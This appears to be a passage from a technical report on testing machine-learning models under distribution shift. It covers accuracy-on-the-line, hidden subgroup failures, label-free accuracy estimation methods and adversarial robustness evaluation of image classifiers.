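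The loss can be large on Camelyon17, a dataset of image patches from breast cancer patients at hospitals that differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue. Miller and colleagues trained many networks on the same data. Among those that scored 95% on patches from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 95% down to about 50%, which is chance level, so a hospital could not have used in-distribution scores to tell which of these models would work. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, only reduced it.

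### Accuracy on the line

Camelyon17 turned out to be unusual. On most of the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied, a model's in-distribution accuracy predicted its OOD accuracy almost exactly. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to recent neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on the original data against its accuracy on the shifted data. The points fell close to a straight line once both axes were rescaled with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹:

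Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from the centre. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain, and removes the upper limit of 100%, which would otherwise bend the line.

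The R² of the fit was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models scored on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for satellite images. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it only part of the training data moved it along the line but not off it. The two accuracies differed a lot, but in the same way for nearly every model. This regularity is much stronger than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues implies, since that bound allows any pattern within its limits.

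Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose the examples of two classes form round clouds in *d* dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier picks a direction θ of length 1 and checks on which side of the midpoint an example lies. Its accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ/σ), so its probit accuracy is θᵀμ/σ. Now let the shift rescale the centre by α, push it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. The probit accuracy on the shifted data becomes

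θᵀ(αμ + βΔ) / (γσ) = (α/γ) · (θᵀμ/σ) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ

The first term is the old probit accuracy times α/γ. Because α/γ is the same for every classifier, this term produces a straight line. The second term contains θᵀΔ, the overlap between the classifier's direction and a random one. Two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in high dimensions. Their overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so it is nearly zero with thousands of pixels.

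The derivation also shows when the linear relationship can fail. Δ must be unrelated to θ, so an attacker who chooses the shift after studying the classifier can break the relationship. Extra training data that contain information about the shift can lift a model above the line. The clouds must also keep their shape. Miller and colleagues checked this last condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions, but 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variation as the images.

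### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a higher OOD score may mean only that a model is better in general. Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness in 2020 to separate the two:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted by the line

The line is fitted to models trained only on the in-distribution data. As an invented example, suppose its intercept is a = −0.3 and its slope is b = 0.9. Model A has an in-distribution accuracy of 84.1%, which is 1 on the probit scale. Its predicted out-of-distribution accuracy is 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.6 on that scale, or 72.6%.

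| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 72.6% | 80.0% | +7.4 points |
| B | 93.3% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| C | 93.3% | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 points |

Model B is the best choice for the shifted data because it gets the most right. Model A is more interesting to a researcher because something in its design or training protects it from the shift. The ratio used by Corso and colleagues, OOD accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy, doesn't separate general accuracy from effective robustness. A model on this line has a ratio of 0.86 at an in-distribution accuracy of 84.1% and 0.91 at 93.3%, so the ratio rises with general accuracy even when effective robustness stays at zero.

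CLIP has very high effective robustness on sketches, about 31 points even for the model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained without the most similar images. But much of CLIP's robustness came from renditions in its training data. A high value may therefore show only that a model was trained on the kind of input that was supposed to be unfamiliar, while the models that define the line were not.

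Pre-training does not always help in this way. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images did better on both old and new data but stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. On the camera-trap photographs, the same procedure put networks on a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which is useful for new cameras on the ground but not for satellites that always look straight down.

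### When better models do worse

Under some shifts, models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on the new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can be enough to cause this. Shortcuts can also cause it.

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a pattern that helps on the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. It could therefore miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

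*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy on the line can occur even when models rely on shortcuts. Many researchers had taken its prevalence as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If the tube is as good a clue at the test hospital as it was at the training hospitals, a model that relies on it will do better at both, and the line will slope upwards. Such a test doesn't show how the model would perform if the clue became unreliable. The paper derives conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audits still display accuracy on the line, so it calls them misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts.

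The same reasoning may explain why, as Yu and colleagues note, no specialized method for improving OOD performance has shown a significant gain over ordinary training. If the tests contain no harmful change in shortcuts, removing shortcuts won't improve accuracy on them and may discard a useful clue. But the methods may also just be weak, and we can't tell which explanation is right from an upward line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends building tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the old correlations. The line may still predict accuracy well for a new hospital with the same habits as the old ones, but it is hard to know in advance whether the habits are the same.

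### Groups hidden in the average

A test set can also contain a harmful shift even when models that are more accurate on the training distribution are more accurate on the test set too. Suppose one model uses only the lung and is 80% accurate everywhere. A second model also uses the tube, and scores 90% on the training hospitals, 88% on treated patients at a new hospital and 60% on untreated ones. If 80% of the new hospital's test images come from treated patients, the second model's overall accuracy there is 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 60% = 82.4%. This is higher than the first model's 80%, so the second model looks safer, although it is 20 points worse on untreated patients.

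Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched real datasets for such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models got each OOD example right. An optimization procedure then picked a subset of these examples, of a chosen size, on which OOD accuracy was as negatively correlated as possible with in-distribution accuracy. To guard against chance patterns, they tested the correlation on models that were not used to select the subset.

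The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images (about 77%). Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the region around the heart. In a collection of camera-trap photographs, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 images (16%). The images in that subset showed animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rest tended to show animals in the middle of the frame in daylight. The effect was small for some datasets. In a collection of 3,929 sketches, only about 250 formed a subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

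Searching for a negative correlation can produce a misleading result, so the team ran several checks. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not just the hardest or worst-labelled images. When the models used for selection and testing came from different families of networks, the effect was weaker but still present. These checks test the result on new models but not on new images, so they don't establish that the next 70,000 patients would include a similar group. That is harder to check when nobody can describe what the selected images have in common, as with the tissue slides.

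A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost. With 77% of the X-rays in the subset, total accuracy can rise only if accuracy on the other 23% climbs more than three times as fast as accuracy on the subset falls. A correlation of −0.60 might therefore reflect a decline of a percentage point or two, which could still matter to a hospital but would be far less alarming than the correlation suggests. The preprint's abstract says the upward line is "often" an artifact of pooling unlike examples, which the published version softens to "can be".

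Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, a newer kind that learns from images paired with text, without training them on the task. On the same selected subsets, the correlations were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The team declines to call this robustness. Because the models weren't trained on the task, neither set of images was in-distribution in the usual sense, and since many of the datasets are public, the models may already have trained on both. Unknown training data is therefore a problem even for tests with perfect labels.

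An average over many benchmarks is a poor guide for choosing a model or training method. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one test of whether models rely on shortcuts performed poorly on another, and they advise choosing methods by the benchmark most similar to the problem. A hospital worried that a model relies on chest tubes would do better to label a few hundred X-rays of its own untreated patients and score the candidates on those than to compare their averages on benchmarks of camera-trap photos and sketches.

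## Predicting accuracy on new data without labels

Testers often can't get labels for new data. A hospital may have no radiologist with time to label a few hundred X-rays, and a bank may not learn whether a borrower defaults until months after making the loan. Testers then have to estimate a trained model's accuracy on the new inputs using only the model, the unlabelled inputs, and labelled validation data from the training distribution.

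The easiest estimate of accuracy on new data is the validation accuracy, which is usually far too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested this estimate on a range of ImageNet networks in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. It was off by an average of 23 percentage points on natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames, and by 33 points on synthetic corruptions.

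### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, and half of them have sepsis. Of the 100 patients with sepsis, 90 have a fever, and so do 20 of the 100 without it. A model that predicts sepsis whenever a patient has a fever is right about 170 patients, or 85%. At a second hospital, 27% of patients have a fever, but nobody knows yet which patients there have sepsis.

Sepsis may be rarer there, while fever is as common as before both among patients with sepsis and among those without it. This kind of change is called label shift. If 10% of patients have sepsis, then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27% have a fever, which matches the data. The model's accuracy is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 80% = 81%.

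Alternatively, fever may be rarer while the chance of sepsis among patients with a fever, and among those without, stays the same. This is called covariate shift. At the first hospital, 90 of the 110 patients with a fever had sepsis, and 80 of the 90 without a fever did not. If those proportions still hold, the accuracy is 0.27 × 90/110 + 0.73 × 80/90, or about 87%.

The second hospital's inputs are identical in both cases, so testers cannot tell from the inputs alone which accuracy is right. If they know the kind of shift, they can estimate accuracy by reweighting the labelled patients from the first hospital. Under covariate shift, the weights reflect how much more or less common each input has become, and under label shift, how much more or less common each class has become. If the definition of sepsis may also have changed, any accuracy from 0 to 100% is possible.

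In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that testers can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if their assumptions fix the probability of each answer for every new input, even when they know the source distribution and the new inputs perfectly. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original task. Every practical method therefore relies on some assumption about the shift or the model that unlabelled data alone cannot confirm.

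### Estimates from confidence

A neural classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If the model were well calibrated on the new data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. Most networks are overconfident on unfamiliar data, so two methods use the validation data to correct for this. Here are ten validation images and ten new ones, with invented numbers:

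| | Validation images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.88, 0.75, 0.62 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.74, 0.68, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Average confidence | 90% | 80% |
| Share above 0.80 | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | Unknown |

Guillory and colleagues proposed difference of confidences, which estimates accuracy on new data by subtracting the drop in average confidence from the validation accuracy. If validation accuracy is 80% and average confidence is 10 points lower on the new data, the estimate is 70%. The method assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets.

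Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, works in two steps:

1. Choose a cut-off so that the share of validation images above it equals the validation accuracy. The model got eight of the ten validation images right, so the cut-off must lie between 0.75 and 0.88, for instance at 0.80.
2. Report the share of new images above the same cut-off. Six of the ten qualify, so the estimate is 60%.

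ATC requires only that the number of mistakes above the cut-off equal the number of correct answers below it, on both the validation data and the new data. For the same ten new images, raw confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 80%, the difference of confidences gives 70%, and ATC gives 60%. Finding out which is closest would require labels.

Guillory's team fitted predictors on corrupted images and tested them on natural shifts. Standard measures of the distance between two distributions gave unreliable estimates there, while the difference of confidences cut the prediction error by 46%. Garg's team found that ATC was off by an average of 0.8 points on natural shifts from ImageNet, compared with 5.8 for the difference of confidences. ATC did much worse when the new images showed subtypes absent from training, such as dog breeds the model had never seen. On four such tests, its average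 error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

A single correction for all classes causes another problem when one class is much more common than the rest. Models trained on such data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, and adjusting both in the same way can make these errors worse. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present a tool called MOVAL that adjusts each class separately. It can therefore estimate sensitivity, which for skin lesions is the share of malignant ones that the model catches, as well as accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 lesions are malignant, a classifier that calls them all harmless is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. Across 6,572 test settings, they report an estimation error 43% lower than with earlier methods for real-world classification, and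 more than 50% lower for segmentation (outlining a region such as a lesion). They designed MOVAL mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and it assumes that each class's adjustment remains valid on the new data.

### Agreement between networks

Testers can check whether two networks give the same answer without knowing the right one. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, did this for pairs drawn from hundreds of networks. Where the networks' accuracies on old and new data fall on a straight line, their rates of agreement do too, and the two lines nearly coincide. Where the accuracies scatter, the rates of agreement also scatter. In its simplest form, the resulting method has four steps:

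1. Collect several networks trained for the same task, and compute how often each pair agrees on the validation data and on the new data.
2. Plot the two rates against each other on the probit scale and fit a line.
3. If the points lie far from the line, distrust the estimate.
4. Otherwise, use the line to convert a network's validation accuracy into an estimate for the new data.

For satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A network with 50% validation accuracy has a probit value of 0, so its predicted probit value on the new data is −0.121, which is an accuracy of 45.2%. The true accuracy line, which requires labels, had an intercept of −0.163 and gives 43.5%. On datasets where the relationship held, the average error was at most 2 percentage points. The check in step 3 also worked on Camelyon17, the tissue slides on which similar networks had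 very different accuracies at a new hospital. R² was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, and a tester could have used the agreement value, which needs no labels, to see that the line would not predict accuracy reliably.

The two lines have been observed to coincide, but nobody has shown that they must, and the match appears to be specific to neural networks. For other classifiers, such as random forests, the accuracies can lie on a line while the agreement line has a different slope or intercept. Even for neural networks, the slopes on CIFAR-10.2 were 0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement. Shared mistakes are a greater danger. If every network has learned to look for a chest tube instead of a collapsed lung, they can agree perfectly while all missing the same untreated patients.

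A model with very different training is less likely to share those mistakes. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use as a reference a foundation model, which is trained on a very broad collection of data. Their method, FRAP, first rescales the probabilities of a foundation model such as CLIP to match the confidence levels of the classifier under test. It then averages the two models' predictions for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how well the classifier's prediction fits the average. FRAP converts these scores into an estimated error rate using a cut-off from the validation data, much as ATC does.

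With CLIP as the reference, FRAP's estimates were off by an average of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. With SigLIP, a similar foundation model, they were off by 7.32, worse than the earlier method. FRAP gave the best estimates on 6 of 18 datasets. The gain is small and depends on how well the foundation model handles the subject, so it may not extend to specialized images such as tissue slides.

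### A bound on the error

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model may prefer a figure that its error is unlikely to exceed. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) obtain such a figure by training a second classifier to agree with the model on the old data and disagree as much as possible on the new data.

Let S be the old distribution, T the new one, h the model and c the critic. The disagreement discrepancy is

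Δ(h, c) = disagreement of h and c on T − disagreement of h and c on S

Now replace the critic with the true answers, y\*. Disagreeing with the true answers is the same as making an error, so

error of h on T = error of h on S + Δ(h, y\*)

The last term is unknown. But nature does not pick the true answers to make this particular model fail, whereas the critic's training aims at exactly that. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that Δ(h, y\*) is no larger than Δ(h, c), which gives, with high probability,

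error of h on T ≤ measured error of h on S + measured Δ(h, c) + sampling term

Suppose a model has a 10% error rate on 10,000 validation images, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of those and on 30% of 10,000 new images. The discrepancy is 26 points, and the sampling term at 99% confidence is about 3.4 points. Adding both to the 10% validation error gives an upper bound of 39.4% on the model's error on new data. With only 68 new images, as in some of the tests, the sampling term is more than 18 points.

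The bound is much tighter than that of Ben-David and colleagues, which has to hold for every classifier a learning method could produce. Here the critic only has to challenge one model, and it is a simple linear classifier that works from the model's learned features or its output scores. Tests on 11 image datasets gave these results for ordinary training methods:

| Method | Average gap between estimated and true error | Share of cases in which the true error stayed within the estimate |
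|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic, using output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic, using all features | 28.1 points | 100% |

ATC came closer on average, but the looser figure is more useful for a safety decision because ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points. The earlier methods also tended to overestimate accuracy more as true accuracy fell, so they were least reliable where a warning mattered most.

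The guarantee still depends on its assumption. Some training methods deliberately make old and new data hard to tell apart in the model's features. This makes it hard to find a critic that agrees with the model on old data but disagrees on new data, and with these methods the share of valid bounds fell to 75%. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from the assumption. Concept shift also breaks the assumption, because the critic uses only the inputs, and a new definition of sepsis doesn't change them.

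### How well the methods rank models

Choosing among models requires only ranking them by accuracy, which is easier than predicting each model's accuracy. ODP-Bench, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2025, tests how well ten prediction methods rank models, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it compares the predicted ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for a random order and −1 for a reversed one. The team considers a method effective if its correlation is above 0.7.

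| Dataset | Change | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| FMoW | Time and region | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 4 |
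| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Worst-served group | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Worst-served group | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. This pattern holds overall but has exceptions. Six of the ten methods fell short on the synthetic corruptions in ImageNet-C, while nine succeeded on NICO++, a collection of photographs with changed backgrounds. ATC and agreement also ranked models well on several natural shifts, though on some of these, ranking by validation accuracy would probably have given nearly the same order. On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, a hospital that used some of the predictions to choose between models would have tended to pick the worse ones.

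Shortcuts explain part of the failure. In the CelebA photographs, most blond people in the training data are women, so models classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence then counts these mistakes as correct predictions. The same methods worked fairly well on another dataset that was divided into groups without such a misleading association.

STAMP, the method of Mahbub and Biswas, ranks models without any data from the new site. For chest X-rays, it compares a model's outputs on successive images of the same patient with its outputs on images of different patients:

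STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference, same patient) / (average squared difference, different patients)

If the averages are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. A high score means the outputs depend more on the patient than on incidental differences between images. Across 44 models, the scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.86 with performance on three outside collections. On a fourth, which tests only for pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31, rising to 0.66 when the score used only the pneumonia output.

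These correlations are high, but a simpler measure, the models' ordinary test scores at the source hospital, predicted outside performance about as well. On the first three collections, those scores had linear correlations of 0.79 to 0.83 with outside performance, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for STAMP, and the difference was not statistically significant. STAMP did help to explain which models departed from the general trend. But because it uses no target data, it gives the same ranking for every new hospital and can't show that one of them is unusually difficult.

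### Late labels and faulty data

Before relying on any of these methods, testers should ask how many labels they could get. An accuracy estimate from a random sample of 40 labelled items from the new data has a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 points. At that maximum, the average error is about 6.3 points, roughly the same as FRAP's, and the estimate needs no assumption about the shift. Label-free methods are most useful when labels arrive late, or when there are too many models and sites to label even a few dozen items for each.

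In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service, a case where labels arrive late. If the data suddenly show less listening, people may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a fault in the company's software may have replaced some of their activity counts with zeros while their behaviour stayed the same. The recorded activity can look the same in both cases.

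The team simulated both causes and tried two estimators. Reweighting gives more weight to old labelled users who resemble the current ones, which assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport pairs current records with old ones and uses the old labels, which assumes that only the way the data were recorded changed. The errors below are errors in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of users it predicts will leave who actually do.

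| Cause | Error of reweighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Users are less active | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity data are missing | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked only for the cause it assumes. When both causes were present, both estimators did worse than assuming no change in performance, which gave an error of 0.06. Leest and colleagues therefore use information from outside the dataset. Engineers record which steps of the data processing have failed, reproduce those failures on old labelled data, and reweight that data to match the current users. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. An unrecorded fault will still look like a change in the population.

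### Detecting an unusual input

OOD detection is a different task from predicting accuracy. A detector flags individual inputs that seem unlike the training data, for instance because they lie far from the training examples or because the model's confidence is low. As Lohn points out, a flag gives little information about how the model will behave. A detector might flag every night-time image from a pedestrian camera, whether the model is right on 90% of them or 40%. A detector can also miss inputs that the model gets wrong. An X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung may look ordinary, but a model that relies on chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs will still fail on it.

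Lohn argues that detection is directly valuable only where a system has a safe fallback. For example, driver-assistance software can hand control to the driver. The car industry's safety standard takes the driver's control into account, so a fairly unreliable system may be acceptable. That allowance shrinks as cars become more automated.

A system without a driver may still be able to rely less on the doubtful component. If a camera's images look strange, the car can give more weight to radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then depends on fewer sensors, and the gain is limited if the sensors tend to fail in the same weather. Lohn's examples of systems without this option include military systems cut off from communications and cyber defences that act too fast for a person to intervene. Their certifiers have to estimate accuracy on the unusual inputs, and label-free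 estimates tend to be least reliable when the shift is large.

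## Worst-case tests with adversarial inputs

A degradation curve shows how a model performs under fixed distortions that aren't tailored to its particular weaknesses. An adversarial test allows a similar amount of change but searches for a change that makes the model fail. To a person, the resulting adversarial input can look identical to the original.

Testers first fix a set of permitted changes. For small images, the usual rule is that no colour value may move by more than ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial robustness is then the model's accuracy under the worst permitted change, also called robust accuracy. With f for the model, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the change:

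robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of [minimum over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1(f(x + δ) = y)]

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and 1(…) is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. A single δ that fools the model makes the minimum for that image 0. Accuracy under random change replaces the minimum with an average over random δ of the same size. If, for every image, one permitted change in a million fools the model, its accuracy under random change is 99.9999%, but its robust accuracy is zero.

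A simple model shows why the worst change can do much more damage than a random one. An image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, and a linear classifier might multiply each value by a weight of size *w* and add up the results. If every value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about √3072 · εw, or 55εw. If every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by 3,072εw, which is 55 times as much. Real networks are not linear, and researchers still disagree about why these networks are so easy to fool. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that classifies 94.78% of the tiny images in CIFAR-10 correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

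### Attacks give an upper bound

Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers run an attack. A typical attack computes how each value in the image affects the model's error, moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings any value outside the permitted range back into it, and repeats. If the attack finds a change that makes the model give a wrong answer, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, a stronger attack might still succeed, so the share of images on which the attack fails is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

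That bound can be far too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, and ran it on 49 models from papers that proposed defences. An image counted as robust only if all four attacks failed on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for every model but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. These four CIFAR-10 models show how much the result depends on the attack:

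| Model | No attack | Gradient attack, usual objective | Gradient attack, new objective | Search for smallest change | Random search | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| B | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| C | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
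| D | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

A tester who used only the usual gradient attack would have ranked model D as the most robust of the four, although it has no robustness. Croce and Hein traced a similar failure of the attack on model B to the model's output scores, which were so large that the computer rounded nearly all the gradients to zero. This left the attack with no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack far more effective without changing any of the model's answers.

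AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and gave two figures for each, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. The second figure is needed because a defence can withstand a fixed suite of attacks and still fail against an attack designed for that defence. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it only as a minimum test.

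### Certificates give a lower bound

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters the model's answer for a given image. The share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate is a lower bound on its robust accuracy. For one model that Croce and Hein tested, which reads handwritten digits, the certificate covers 93.32% of the images and the attacks failed on 93.96%, so its robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

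Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around the problem by building a new classifier on top of the network:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy with the original network, and answer with the most common class.
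3. Estimate the probability p_A of the most common class and the probability p_B of the runner-up, and compute a radius R.

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The new classifier gives the same answer for every change to the input whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is less than R. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

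The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues ask which network, among all those that give class A to 99% of the original cloud, would give A to the fewest copies after the shift. The answer is one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of copies in class A falls to

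Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For a change of length 1, A's share of the vote is Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%, so A still wins. At a length of 1.16, the share falls to 50% and the answer can flip. Every other network with the same p_A does at least as well, so the guarantee holds however the network works.

A radius of 1.16 is small. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of length 1.16 moves each value by less than one step out of 255. An attack that moves every value by 8 steps has a length of about 12, far outside the guarantee. A network that can classify 99% of copies under random noise of length about 194 is guaranteed only against chosen changes of length up to 1.16.

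The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to estimate the probabilities with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. Their classifiers were correct and certified on 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. Larger radii require more noise, which hides detail. The classifier that did best at a radius of 3 was only 44% accurate on unaltered photographs, compared with 67% for the one that did best at 0.5. The certificate also doesn't cover other kinds of change, such as turning a photograph slightly or adding snow, which can change it by far more than any of these radii.

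### Image robustness after a decade of work

The most successful defence has been adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and teach the model to classify the altered versions correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger models and more data would be enough to solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted formulas such as

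loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Using these formulas to choose the size of the model and the dataset, they raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from about 71% to 73.71%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

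To find out why the curve levels off, the team looked at the 2,629 test images on which the attacks had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, classified each one. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, for instance because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

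Some of the measured gap between machines and people therefore comes from a fault in the test, since a change of 8 steps per value can alter what a tiny image shows. The team puts human accuracy on the full attacked set at about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling for machines. This match is limited evidence because the estimate assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, and it rests on three people who knew the project. The attacks were also aimed at the network, so the result doesn't show how people would do against changes designed to fool them.

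Salvatore and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision, and they proposed a geometric explanation. For each class, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network assigned the class with more than 90% confidence, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real CIFAR-10 images of one class varied in about 10. CLIP showed the same pattern, even when the "class" was a string of random letters. If a class fills nearly the whole space, every image lies close to it, so a small change can move an image into that class.

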